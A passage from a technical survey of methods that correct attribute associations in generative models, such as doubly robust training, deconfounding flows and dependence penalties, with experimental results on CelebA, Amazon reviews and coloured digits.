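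The evidence is weaker for the other half of double robustness, that DoubleGen still works when only the propensity model is wrong. In that case, it does better than weighting on the face features but worse on the general features, where it is hardly better than no correction. With both models wrong, it is worse than no correction on the general features. DoubleGen's kernel distance is also lower with the wrong propensity model than with the right one. A wrong model should not improve the results, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

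Luedtke and Fukumizu had no photographs of the counterfactual population to evaluate against, so they reweighted the test photographs using the same kinds of auxiliary models as in training, fitted on the test data. An unrecorded confounder would therefore distort both training and evaluation, and might not show up in the scores. The scores also do not show the share of women among the generated faces, which a fairness evaluation would measure first.

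### Product reviews

The second experiment has a known correct answer. Luedtke and Fukumizu used Amazon reviews from a collection of about 570 million, with X consisting of 33 product categories and five other features, such as the length of the product's title. They invented the chosen attribute A and based its propensity on how often reviews in each category come from verified purchases. They exaggerated the differences between products and lowered the average propensity to about 3.5%.

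They started from verified reviews only and drew A at random for each one. For reviews that did not receive the chosen value, they substituted the text of a random unverified review. The counterfactual distribution is therefore the distribution of all verified reviews, and about 150 million held-out verified reviews show what a corrected generator should write. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, by training about 5.5 million added parameters. The outcome model again chose among 200 similar examples. The wrong propensity model left out the product category, while the wrong outcome model used only the product category.

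MAUVE measures how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of real text, and higher scores are better. Each review begins with a star rating, so the last column also compares the distributions of ratings, giving the distance between them in stars.

| Auxiliary models | Method | MAUVE | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncorrected | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| Both right | Plug-in | 0.81 | 0.017 |
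| Both right | Weighting | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| Both right | DoubleGen | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| Outcome wrong | Plug-in | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| Outcome wrong | DoubleGen | 0.82 | 0.017 |
| Propensity wrong | Weighting | 0.80 | 0.017 |
| Propensity wrong | DoubleGen | 0.82 | 0.012 |
| Both wrong | DoubleGen | 0.82 | 0.017 |

Every correction improves on the uncorrected model, but DoubleGen is not clearly better than the simpler methods. Weighting with the correct propensities matches the star ratings best. The plug-in method does no worse with the incorrect outcome model than with the correct one, so the incorrect model is not wrong enough to test robustness. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the real reviews, hardly changes (19.9 without correction and 19.8 for most corrected versions).

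Word counts show the effect more clearly. Book reviews rarely received the chosen value, and the word "book" or "books" appears in only 0.24% of the uncorrected model's reviews, compared with 4.2% of the real reviews and 4.4% of DoubleGen's. An average over all the text can therefore change little even when one group nearly disappears.

Sampling settings could still undo some of the correction. Many language models run at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. Luedtke and Fukumizu note that samples drawn with such settings come from a narrower version of the target distribution, in which the share of rare groups may shrink again.

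### Generators that receive both attributes

Weights that depend only on A and X no longer affect what an ideal network learns if the generator takes both as input, so that a user can ask it for a blond man. The best noise prediction is still a mean, but now over the photographs of blond men alone. Counting each of these photographs 2.5 times multiplies both the sum of the noise and the number of photographs by 2.5, so the mean stays the same.

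Real networks may be too small, or train too briefly, to fit every combination well. The weights then determine which combinations they fit poorly. Melnychuk and Feuerriegel make the same point about generators that receive all of X. With enough data, weighted and unweighted training lead to the same result if the model can represent the true distribution, but the results can differ drastically if it can't. Weighting can therefore improve such a generator only on combinations that it would otherwise generate poorly.

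Sakurai and Yamanishi pursue this gain with DR-Diff, which fine-tunes an existing diffusion model instead of training a new one. The weight is w = P(A=a) / P(A=a | X=x), or 2.5 for blond men in the invented collection. Instead of the noise added to a picture, the network learns to predict a *pseudo-target*:

pseudo-target = base prediction + η · w · (true noise − base prediction)

The base prediction comes from the existing model, and η is a step size. If the base model is perfect, the pseudo-target equals the true noise on average, whatever the weights. Otherwise, a network that fits the pseudo-target perfectly keeps a fraction 1 − ηw of the base model's error. With η = 1, a weight of 0.625 leaves 37.5% of the error, while a weight of 2.5 overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction. Sakurai and Yamanishi therefore prove that fine-tuning reduces the error under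 the target distribution if η is less than 2 divided by the largest weight. In their experiments, they set η = 1 and cap the weights at 1.9.

By the same formula, a weight of 1 would remove the error completely, while a weight of 1.9 leaves 81% of the squared error. Rare combinations have the largest weights, so a network that fitted the pseudo-target perfectly could improve least on the combinations that most need it. Ordinary continued training, which is the special case η = w = 1, would have a better ideal solution. But the first updates in fine-tuning are proportional to w, so the network initially corrects rare combinations faster. DR-Diff's advantage must therefore depend on stopping before the fit is perfect or on the network's limited capacity. Correct weights are enough for DoubleGen to reach the right answer but not for DR-Diff, which Sakurai and Yamanishi call only "pseudo-doubly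 robust".

They tested it on two synthetic datasets of 5,000 points. Causal Cluster has clusters in two dimensions, and Swiss Roll has spirals embedded in ten dimensions. For combinations of attributes that were extremely rare in training, they compared 300 generated points with 300 true ones, using a distance averaged over one-dimensional projections. The table gives the median distance over 25 runs (lower is better).

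| Method | Causal Cluster | Swiss Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Base model with classifier-free guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

On Causal Cluster, where the base model was already accurate, the gain was small compared with the variation between runs. On Swiss Roll, DR-Diff reduced the distance by 23% and did about as well as weighted training from scratch, using 40 additional epochs (passes through the data) instead of 200.

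Some of this gain could come from longer training alone. Sakurai and Yamanishi repeated the experiment with random weights between 0 and 1.9, which average close to 1 and so approximate ordinary continued training. The Swiss Roll distance fell by only 8%, from 4.570 to 4.225, so the estimated weights appear to account for most of the improvement.

### Classifiers trained on generated examples

Sakurai and Yamanishi also used DR-Diff to generate training data for classifiers. The LSAC dataset describes 21,791 law students, and the classifier predicts whether each student will pass the bar exam. Jigsaw contains 405,130 online comments, which the classifier labels as toxic or harmless. For Jigsaw, DR-Diff represented each generated comment as a list of 768 numbers instead of readable text.

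For every training example that a classifier got wrong, one method generates eight new ones with the same attributes, four with the original label and four with the opposite label. The baselines are duplicating the misclassified examples (oversampling) and a standard method of weighting the classifier's loss (reweighing). A false positive is a student wrongly expected to pass or a harmless comment wrongly called toxic. The gaps in the table are between white and non-white students, and between comments that do and do not mention Black identity.

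| Training data | LSAC accuracy | LSAC false-positive gap | Jigsaw accuracy | Jigsaw false-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.1% | 51.1 points | 91.0% | 8.2 points |
| Oversampling | 90.2% | 30.5 points | 90.5% | 11.9 points |
| Reweighing | 90.2% | 14.5 points | 90.8% | 0.3 points |
| DR-Diff | 90.7% | 43.7 points | 90.8% | 4.6 points |

DR-Diff reduces both gaps with little loss of accuracy. Reweighing reduces them further, but on LSAC it does so by predicting that almost every non-white student will pass. Their false-positive rate rises from 38.5% to 99.0%, and accuracy for them falls from 75.5% to 59.2%. On Jigsaw, the classifier originally detects 46.5% of toxic comments that mention Black identity. This falls to 24.7% with reweighing and 40.3% with DR-Diff. DR-Diff slightly widens the gap for comments that mention men, from an already small 1.4 points to 1.7.

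These figures come from a single run. Sakurai and Yamanishi did not try the same procedure with examples from the uncorrected diffusion model, so the improvement may come from adding examples with both labels rather than from the pseudo-target.

### Attributes with more than two values

DoubleGen produces a generator for one value of the attribute at a time, so a developer who wants faces of every age would have to train a separate generator for each age. If age is continuous, the propensity of any exact value is zero, so its inverse is undefined. One could divide by a probability density instead, but the estimated ratios are often unstable.

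Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, extend DoubleGen to such attributes with a method called ADIGen. It replaces the inverse propensity with a *Riesz representer*, a function α₀(A, X) that reweights the observed data so that averages match those under the desired distribution of A. ADIGen learns this function directly by choosing the α that minimises

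E[α(A, X)²] − 2 · E*[α(A, X)]

where E is the average over the observed data and E* is the average when each person's X stays the same but A comes from the desired distribution. By the definition of α₀, E*[α] equals E[α₀ · α]. The expression is therefore the mean squared difference between α and α₀ minus a constant, and a developer can compute it without estimating a density. Luedtke and Fukumizu used the same technique for the inverse propensity in their face experiment, where A had only two values.

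ADIGen trains a single generator for all values of A and keeps the product form of the error bound. It also adds a penalty to favour relationships that stay stable across environments, such as data from different sources. The method still requires a form of positivity. Kim, Zhu and colleagues support it with proofs but no experiments.

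## Transforming observed samples with a learned flow

DoubleGen and the other methods in the previous section train a generator that starts from noise. Dance and colleagues start instead from photographs that already show the chosen attribute, and train a network to transform them so that the collection has the right proportions. They call this a *deconfounding flow*. In the invented collection, 80% of the blond people are women and the target is 50%. For every 1,000 starting photographs of blond people, the network has to turn 300 of the 800 women into men, and could in principle leave the other 700 photographs unchanged.

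### Why observed photographs are a good start

The observed and counterfactual distributions are mixtures of the same components, so if positivity holds, every picture that can occur under one can occur under the other. In the invented collection, a picture's probability changes by a factor between 0.625 and 2.5, the two weights from inverse propensity weighting. Dance and colleagues prove that the two distributions therefore have the same support (the set of possible outputs) and equally heavy tails.

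A flow from noise has to create both the separate clusters and the heavy tails. A continuous map can't split a connected cloud of noise into separate pieces, and a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can't make the tails heavier.

The two distributions are also close when the association is weak. Their total variation distance satisfies

TV(P(Y(a)), P(Y | A=a)) ≤ D · TV(P(X), P(X | A=a))

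where D is the largest total variation distance between the pictures for any two values of X, such as blond women and blond men. The last factor is 0.3 for the invented collection, the gap between 80% and 50% women. D cannot exceed one, so the distance is at most 0.3. It equals 0.3 if every picture clearly shows the person's sex. The distance between photographs and pure noise is close to one.

Total variation measures how many pictures have to change, and a second theorem bounds how much they change. With two groups, the root-mean-square change under the best possible map is at most √0.3, or about 55%, of the distance between the blond women's pictures and the blond men's. The distance between groups is large for sex and smaller for an attribute such as hair colour, which affects only part of the image.

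Finally, some features do not depend on X. If blond women and blond men appear against the same backgrounds, the backgrounds already have the right distribution. Under a further technical condition, a flow exists that corrects the shares and leaves every picture's background unchanged. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that flow.

A flow that makes only small changes can still be hard to simulate. Guan and colleagues construct an example in which the typical change shrinks towards zero while the velocity varies ever more sharply between neighbouring points. Simulating this flow in equal steps gives an infinite Kullback–Leibler error, even with exact velocities.

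### Flow matching step by step

If balanced photographs were available, training would repeat four steps:

1. Draw a starting picture y₀ from the observed blond photographs and a target picture y₁ from the balanced collection.
2. Draw a time t between 0 and 1 and blend the two pictures pixel by pixel, giving yₜ = (1 − t) · y₀ + t · y₁.
3. Give the network yₜ and t, and have it predict the difference y₁ − y₀.
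4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, ‖v(yₜ, t) − (y₁ − y₀)‖².

The two pictures in a training pair do not have to show the same person, or even look similar. Many pairs can produce the same blend, so the best prediction v is the average of their differences. To transform a new picture, the program starts with it at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocities in small steps until t = 1. With exact velocities and small enough steps, this turns the starting distribution into the target distribution.

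The number of steps can affect the share of points that ends up in each cluster. Guan and colleagues tested a flow between two mixtures of the same eight clusters, using exact velocities. Many points ended up in the wrong clusters with four steps, while 64 steps closely reproduced the target shares.

### Training without balanced samples

The first step requires target pictures, and no one has photographs of the counterfactual population. Dance and colleagues therefore use the corrected loss of DoubleGen, the method of Luedtke and Fukumizu, with an observed photograph y₀ in place of noise as the starting point. Rearranged, the loss for one training example is

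w · ℓ(y, y₀) + (1 − w) · ℓ(ŷ, y₀), with w = 1(A=a) / π̂(x)

where ℓ(y, y₀) is the flow-matching loss with y as the target and ŷ is the outcome model's picture.

The new starting point adds a complication. Developers know the distribution of the noise exactly, but they have to estimate the distribution of blond photographs from data. Dance and colleagues account for this with an *efficient influence function*, which describes how an estimate responds to small changes in the data distribution. Here the estimate is the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the network. Besides the usual doubly robust terms, the function contains a new one:

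1(A=a) / P(A=a) · [χ(y) − mean of χ over examples with A=a]

where χ(y) is the average gradient when y is the starting picture. The term subtracts a mean from each value, so it averages to zero over the blond photographs if the program draws its starting pictures from the same data on which it computes the loss. Developers therefore never have to calculate it. The estimated gradient is still doubly robust.

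The average has to include people who are not blond. Guan and colleagues noticed that one algorithm in the first version of the paper used only the examples with A=a. With a perfect outcome model, that algorithm would learn the original proportion of 80% women. They suggest this may have been a mistake in the written algorithm, and the current version of the paper averages over everyone.

### Pairing similar pictures

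Random pairing often matches a blond woman with someone who looks quite different, even though the target collection contains a similar woman. The averaged velocities then tend to pull pictures towards the middle of the distribution before moving them out again. A second version of the method produces shorter, straighter paths by using *optimal transport*, which chooses pairs to minimize the total squared distance between pictures. The program approximates this pairing for each batch, so that a target picture is most likely to be paired with a nearby starting picture.

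However, the program must compute the pairing from the outcome model's images, and the correction treats that pairing as fixed. A wrong outcome model can therefore affect the result even if the propensities are right. Dance and colleagues reduce this risk by reweighting the generated samples until chosen averages match doubly robust estimates, but they omit this step for images because it requires a lot of computation.

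They tested both versions on two-dimensional points with deliberately wrong auxiliary models. The wrong propensity model returned one half for everyone, and the wrong outcome model shifted every point by two units in each direction. The table gives the mean sliced Wasserstein distance from the target over ten seeds (lower is better). This measure projects the samples onto many lines and compares the distributions along each one.

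| Method | Both models right | Propensity wrong | Outcome model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with random pairing | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Flow with optimal transport | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Plug-in flow | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Weighted flow | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The plug-in flow is best when its outcome model is perfect and by far the worst when it is wrong. The optimal-transport version gets somewhat worse with the wrong outcome model, but it still does about as well as the version with random pairing. (The standard deviations for the two corrected flows are around 0.1, so the apparent improvement with a wrong propensity model may be chance.)

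### Blond and brown hair in CelebA

In the experiment on celebrity photographs, A is sex and X is hair colour. Dance and colleagues kept only photographs labelled as showing either blond or brown hair, and removed people with black or grey hair, bald people and people wearing hats. From the rest they drew about 20,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels, choosing the proportions to create a strong association:

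| | Brown, share of all images | Blond, share of all images | Blond within the group | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 27% | 49% | 30% |
| Men | 42% | 3% | 7% | 30% |

The flow for women therefore has to make some blond hair brown, and the flow for men has to do the reverse. For comparison, Dance and colleagues set aside 2,000 other photographs of each sex, with blond hair in 30% of them, so the correct result is known, unlike in Luedtke and Fukumizu's experiment with smiling faces.

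Over three seeds, the average sliced Wasserstein distance between noise and the reference photographs was 0.575 for women and 0.547 for men. The observed photographs were much closer, at 0.066 and 0.059, despite having the wrong hair colours. The flow reduced these distances by 40–50%, to roughly 0.035. The versions with random and optimal-transport pairing both ended closer to the reference photographs than a flow trained from noise, and the optimal-transport version ended closest. It also changed the pictures least, with an average squared velocity per pixel value of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for random pairing and 1.19 for the flow from noise.

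These results show that the outputs became more like the reference photographs, but the paper does not report how many outputs have blond hair. A pixel-based distance also reflects sharpness, lighting and background, so it cannot show whether the share of men with blond hair reached 30% or stopped at 20%. Applying a hair-colour classifier to the outputs would have measured this share more directly.

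The experiment also lacks a simple baseline. Because every photograph has a hair-colour label, a program could reach exactly 30% by drawing the blond men more often and returning the photographs unchanged. But all the blond men would then come from the same 600 or so photographs. A flow can also turn some of the 8,400 brown-haired men blond, so its advantage should be a greater variety of blond men. The sliced Wasserstein distance doesn't measure that variety separately.

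### Coloured digits and other benchmarks

Dance and colleagues also used handwritten digits in colours ranging from blue to red, where A is the digit and X is the colour. In a test with the digits 0, 1 and 6, they trained on 20,000 images in which 0s tended to be blue and 6s red. The target was an even spread of colours for each digit. The table gives averages over the three digits and three seeds.

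| Method | Sliced Wasserstein distance | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleGen, starting from noise | 0.0286 | 95.0 |
| Flow with random pairing | 0.0195 | 40.4 |
| Flow with optimal transport | 0.0139 | 30.3 |

The observed images already contain well-formed digits, so the flow mainly has to change their colour. All three methods used a very small network, which may have made it especially hard to learn to generate digits from noise. For the digit 6, random pairing had the same sliced Wasserstein distance as DoubleGen, and only optimal transport improved on DoubleGen.

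Guan and colleagues used a related method that adds noise while following the flow, and measured the colours directly. They report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap between the generated and target colours fell from 0.266 to 0.079 for 6s and from 0.260 to 0.063 for pictures of ankle boots, so the flow removed about 70–75% of it. Sampling error with 5,000 images would usually produce a gap of less than 0.03, so part of the association probably remained.

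Simulations with a single numerical outcome give a clearer test of the theory about support and tails. Dance and colleagues compared flows that start from observed data with flows that start from noise, measuring the Wasserstein distance between each flow's samples and the true distribution. With bell-shaped outcomes, starting from noise gave a slightly smaller distance (0.13 against 0.15), but the difference was well within the variation between trials. Starting from observed data gave a smaller distance with heavy-tailed outcomes (0.71 against 1.04) and with outcomes in two separate intervals (0.04 against 0.08).

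They also used four standard benchmarks for causal estimators. One contains real data about US retirement savings plans, to which they added simulated outcomes in two separate intervals. The flow had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.07 for DoubleGen using the same kind of network. Across the four benchmarks, no competing method had a lower average error than the flow.

### Before and after

In this experiment A is sex, and the intervention would make everyone a woman. A deconfounding flow can convincingly turn a picture of a blond woman into one of a similar woman with brown hair, but the second picture does not show how the first woman would have looked under the intervention. She is already a woman, so by consistency her potential outcome is her actual photograph, with her own hair colour. The flow changes her hair colour because its outputs have to represent the whole population, including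 the brown-haired men.

Many maps between the two distributions are also possible. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) describes conditions under which flow matching yields a unique map that preserves ranks, a multidimensional version of keeping everyone in the same order. These conditions can determine which map the flow estimates, but the assumption that real people would keep their ranks under an intervention remains untestable.

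### What the method needs

Training requires a label for X on every example, but the trained flow does not need one to transform a picture. The CelebA experiment used only clear cases of two hair colours, so it does not show how well the method handles ambiguous labels or many attributes.

Positivity is also essential. If the collection had no blond men, the theorem about shared support would no longer apply, and the flow would have to create them from starting photographs that contain none. Rare combinations still receive large weights, as in DoubleGen, and Dance and colleagues warn that the flow may then be hard to learn.

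A deterministic flow can produce only one output per starting picture, so Dance and colleagues create new starting points by adding a little random noise to each photograph. In the CelebA experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. Too much noise can blur the outputs. Guan and colleagues got substantially better images of ankle boots with a noise level of 0.005 than with 0.01. Too little noise leaves the starting photograph recognisable, and if the flow changes only the hair, the output is a near-copy of a real person's picture.

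A developer could instead use an ordinary generator to supply the starting pictures, but its errors would carry over. Suppose a flow has learned to turn three in eight blond women into men, which balances a starting collection that is 80% women. If the generator exaggerates the association and supplies 90% women, the flow returns 56% women instead of 50%.

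## Penalising dependence between attributes during training

Reweighting and learned flows both change the distribution that training aims at. Developers can also keep the training data as they are and add a term to the loss that is zero only if the attributes are independent in the model:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · dependence

In the invented collection, the ordinary loss is lowest at 80% women for "blond" and 40% for "not blond", while the penalty is lowest when the two shares are equal. If the penalty is the squared difference between the shares, and training adjusts only those shares, the total loss is lowest at 58% and 47% for λ = 1, and at 51% and 50% for λ = 10. As λ grows, both shares approach 50%, because this is the single value that best fits all 1,000 photographs. A strong penalty can therefore lead to the population share without any estimate of the propensities.

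Published methods apply the penalty to the finished outputs, to the attribute probabilities implied by a diffusion model's predictions, or to the latent code, a list of numbers from which some generators build an image.

### Penalties on the outputs

The idea comes from work on tabular data such as census records. FairGAN (2018) trained a discriminator to predict the sensitive group of each generated record, and trained the generator to prevent this while keeping the records realistic. CFGAN (2019) generated each attribute from its causes in an assumed causal graph. *Conditionally Independent Data Generation* (Ahuja, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to conditional independence, for example between sex and predicted income among people with the same legitimate qualifications. Two extra discriminators are trained to distinguish generated incomes from random ones, and only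 one also receives the person's sex as input. If sex and income are independent given the qualifications, this input gives no advantage, so the difference between the discriminators can serve as a penalty.

For images, Nam and colleagues developed FICS, which has a version that doesn't need labels for sex. In that version, they first train an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair. It makes larger errors on blond men, who are rare in its training data. A loss at the 20th percentile among generated blond men is at about the 70th percentile among all generated blond people. A large loss is therefore a sign that a picture belongs to a minority group, even without group labels.

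The generator's loss then becomes

GAN loss + 0.01 · Σ cross-entropy(classifier's prediction, wrong label)

where the sum runs over all labels other than the requested one. For a picture requested as blond, the extra term is smallest when the classifier thinks the person is not blond. This favours blond men, but it is not zero at independence, and the generator could also reduce it by drawing hair that isn't blond.

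A second step therefore filters the outputs. If D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real, the program accepts the picture with a probability proportional to D/(1 − D). In the earlier example, where the GAN draws blond men and women equally often, this ratio is 0.4 for men and 1.6 for women. The program therefore accepts pictures of women at four times the rate of pictures of men, and 80% of the accepted pictures show women, as in the training data. This version of FICS can undo a generator's exaggeration of the association in the data, but it is designed to preserve the association itself.

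The table gives the share of minority images among real and generated images, as measured by the same classifier. Waterbirds is a dataset of 4,795 images in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

| Request and minority | Real images | Ordinary GAN | FICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people: men | 5.85% | 3.97% | 6.13% |
| People with lipstick: men | 0.80% | 0.28% | 0.33% |
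| Colored MNIST: rarer colour | 20.00% | 0.16% | 23.50% |
| Water birds: land background | 8.72% | 5.52% | 6.75% |
| Land birds: water background | 8.96% | 4.69% | 4.89% |

FICS restores the rarer colour and the blond men, but hardly changes the share of men with lipstick or of land birds over water. Changing the association itself takes more information. With a target of 50% men among blond people, 4,000 balanced reference photographs without sex labels raised the share to 27.04%. A version that uses sex labels on those photographs and replaces the penalty with resampling of the training data reached 47.11%, about what the classifier measures on a truly balanced set. Resampling alone gave 18.23% men and filtering alone 38.49%, so filtering accounted for most of the increase.

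Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a loss on its outputs. The model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates the sex or race of each person. The method then assigns each picture a target category so that the batch has the desired share of each category and the assignments stay close to the classifier's estimates. The loss measures how far those estimates are from the assigned categories. Developers can choose unequal shares, such as 75% young and 25% old people. Because the loss depends on the classifier, the classifier's mistakes carry over to the result. The balance may also shift with the guidance scale, as it did in the fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion that Kim, Kim and colleagues tested.

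### CoInD's penalty on noise predictions

Gaudi and colleagues designed their penalty, CoInD, for diffusion models that accept any subset of the attributes as a request. It measures the gap between the two sampling methods that they had compared in their diagnostic experiment: requesting "4" and "cyan" together, and adding up the separate predictions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a labelled training image and add noise to it.
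2. Choose two of its attributes at random.
3. Have the network predict the noise four times, given both attributes, only the first, only the second, and neither.
4. Add λ · ‖prediction(both) − prediction(first) − prediction(second) + prediction(neither)‖² to the ordinary loss.

The formula follows from the requirement that the attributes be independent given the image. Bayes' rule turns this requirement into an equation between the probabilities of the image under the four requests. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image removes the factors that do not depend on the image. This leaves four *scores*, each of which points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest. A diffusion network's noise prediction is the score multiplied by a known negative number, so no separate classifier is needed. The average squared difference between two scores is called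 the Fisher divergence.

The penalty must act at intermediate noise levels. Digit and colour are both visible in a clean image, so they are trivially independent given the image, even in biased data. The four ideal predictions coincide for pure noise, since neither attribute is visible. At the levels in between, a network that has learned the association between digit and colour treats evidence of a 4 as evidence of the colours that usually accompany it.

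If λ is too large, the network can keep the penalty low by making the same prediction all four times, whatever the request. Gaudi and colleagues suggest first training an ordinary model and setting λ to the ratio of its ordinary loss to its dependence penalty.

The method assumes that the attributes vary independently in the world and that an unrecorded factor, such as how people selected the examples, links them in the training data. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study the same kind of causal model in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*. They measure confounding between two attributes by how far conditioning on each one differs from intervening on it, and prove that the total is twice the attributes' mutual information, so removing the dependence amounts to removing the confounding. The proof doesn't apply if one attribute influences the other, as age influences grey hair.

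### Results on coloured digits

The table compares the conformity scores of an ordinary diffusion model and CoInD at λ = 1. Both models add up separate predictions. The last two columns are for requests that exclude certain colours or digits. With partial support, the scores cover only combinations missing from the training data.

| Training data | Method | Digit and colour | Excluded colour | Excluded digit |
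|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform support | Ordinary | 98.15 | 99.30 | 81.64 |
| Uniform support | CoInD | 99.99 | 99.33 | 89.60 |
| Non-uniform support | Ordinary | 86.10 | 81.61 | 70.44 |
| Non-uniform support | CoInD | 99.95 | 92.41 | 84.98 |
| Partial support | Ordinary | 7.40 | 5.09 | 33.86 |
| Partial support | CoInD | 52.38 | 53.28 | 52.59 |

Training a separate model for each attribute did not solve the problem. With partial support, this approach produced the right digit and colour only 10.85% of the time.

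These scores measure whether the model follows a request that mentions both attributes. For fairness, a request for a 4 of any colour is the more relevant test. With non-uniform support, the entropy of the generated colours rose from 1.71 bits for the ordinary model to 2.63 bits with CoInD. The colours of the 4s in the training data have an entropy of about 3 bits, so CoInD restored much of the variety that the ordinary model lost, but its outputs were still less varied than the biased data. One reason may be that the ordinary loss still trains the prediction for "4" alone towards the usual colours, which conflicts with the other term of the loss.

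### Combinations missing from the training data

CoInD requires every value of each attribute to appear in the training data, and every combination that appears to differ in only one attribute from another combination in the data. These conditions are weaker than positivity, and the invented collection would meet them even without its 50 blond men.

Gaudi and colleagues show how a model could fill such a gap, using four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with one cluster missing from training. The penalty places the centre of the missing cluster at the sum of the centres of its two neighbours minus the centre of the opposite cluster. By analogy, a blond man would be a blond woman plus a dark-haired man minus a dark-haired woman. This works if the effects of the two attributes add together, but the available photographs are not enough to confirm that they do. For example, no photograph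 of a blond woman or a dark-haired man shows a blond beard.

The extrapolation was only partly successful for digits. Some unseen combinations came out correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never, with an average of 52%. When the network received both attributes together, CoInD raised the score from 33% to 69%. CoInD did better on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects with six attributes such as shape, size and wall colour, where it satisfied 91% of requests for unseen combinations, compared with 52% for the ordinary model.

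For the test on faces, Gaudi and colleagues removed all smiling men from CelebA and then had the models generate images of smiling men. They trained one pair of models from scratch and made another pair by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the conformity scores and the FID relative to real photographs of smiling men.

| Model and request | Conformity, ordinary | Conformity, CoInD | FID, ordinary | FID, CoInD |
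|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, both attributes together | 2.5 | 8.6 | 61.2 | 44.0 |
| From scratch, separate predictions added | 10.6 | 8.8 | 95.4 | 43.8 |
| Stable Diffusion, both together | 56.6 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, separate predictions added | 14.2 | 49.2 | 73.5 | 61.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, "smiling" but not "female" | 11.0 | 18.8 | 116.0 | 86.3 |

The models trained from scratch mostly failed. Even with CoInD, more than 90% of the outputs did not count as smiling men, and adding separate predictions gave lower conformity with the penalty than without it. Separate models for each attribute reached 24.2% conformity, but with a much worse FID of 80.4. The smile classifier is wrong on 7.9% of real photographs, so some of the 8.6% that counted as smiling men may not be smiling.

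Stable Diffusion improves more clearly, from 14.2% to 49.2% when the predictions are added. But this result is a weaker test of unseen combinations, since the model had probably learned about smiling men from its original training data. In the printed examples, the ordinary model also adds long hair and make-up when it strengthens a man's smile, while CoInD changes mainly the smile.

CoInD needs labels for a fixed list of attributes, and developers must retrain the model to extend the list. Gaudi and colleagues did not test it on open-ended prompts, where users can mention unlabelled attributes.

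### Separating attributes in a latent code

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Fairness researchers have tried to divide the code into one part for a target attribute, such as smiling, and another for a sensitive attribute, such as sex. If the two parts were independent, a developer could change one without affecting the other.

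Jang and Wang argue in *FADES* (2024) that full separation is impossible when the attributes are associated in the data. If one part of the code reveals hair colour perfectly and the other reveals sex perfectly, the two parts share at least as much information as the labels do, which is 0.091 bits in the invented collection. Training can make the parts independent only by making at least one of them less accurate. Some features are also hard to assign to either part. In CelebA, a moustache is related both to sex and to whether annotators called the person attractive.

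FADES therefore adds a third part for shared information, and a fourth for everything else, such as the background. Its penalty is the conditional mutual information between the predicted target attribute and the sensitive attribute, given the shared part (and the same with the roles reversed). The association can remain in the shared part, while the target and sensitive parts should become independent. The encoder could reduce this penalty by putting all the information about both attributes into the shared part. To discourage this, another term rewards uncertainty in a classifier that is given only the shared part. In a test on face photographs, raising the weight of this term to 0.5 improved both accuracy and fairness, but larger weights made fairness worse, perhaps because they forced shared information back into the other parts.

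*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the four parts but trains two opposing classifiers. One predicts the target attribute from the sensitive part, and the other predicts the sensitive attribute from the target part. The encoder is trained to make both as uncertain as possible. A further term encourages the shared part to contain only information relevant to both attributes. Ma and colleagues describe this as minimising conditional mutual information directly, but their derivation replaces one term with a lower bound. Reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the quantity itself falls, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

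In the main test, a new classifier predicts smiling in CelebA from the target part of the code. FFVAE and GVAE are earlier methods without a shared part. The gaps are between women and men.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 0.892 | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| GVAE | 0.919 | 0.047 | 0.131 |
| FADES | 0.918 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| CAD-VAE | 0.939 | 0.021 | 0.065 |

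CAD-VAE has the best result in every column, but its demographic-parity gap is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. In CelebA's labels, women smile about 13 percentage points more often than men, so a classifier that is right 94% of the time for everyone would have a gap of about 0.12. For the gap to be 0.065, the classifier's error rates would have to differ between the sexes by about five points, more than twice the reported equalised-odds gap. An earlier version of the paper, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), also titled *CAD-VAE*, gives an accuracy of 0.923 and a demographic-parity gap of 0.112, which are consistent with each other.

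These scores measure classifiers and are weak evidence about the images the decoder produces. Jang and Wang tested the images more directly. They trained on coloured digits, 70% of which had their usual colour, then reconstructed test images in which every colour was equally common. After reconstruction with FADES, 93.5% of the images still showed the right digit and 95.3% the right colour. The five other methods preserved the digit in 77% to 87% of images.

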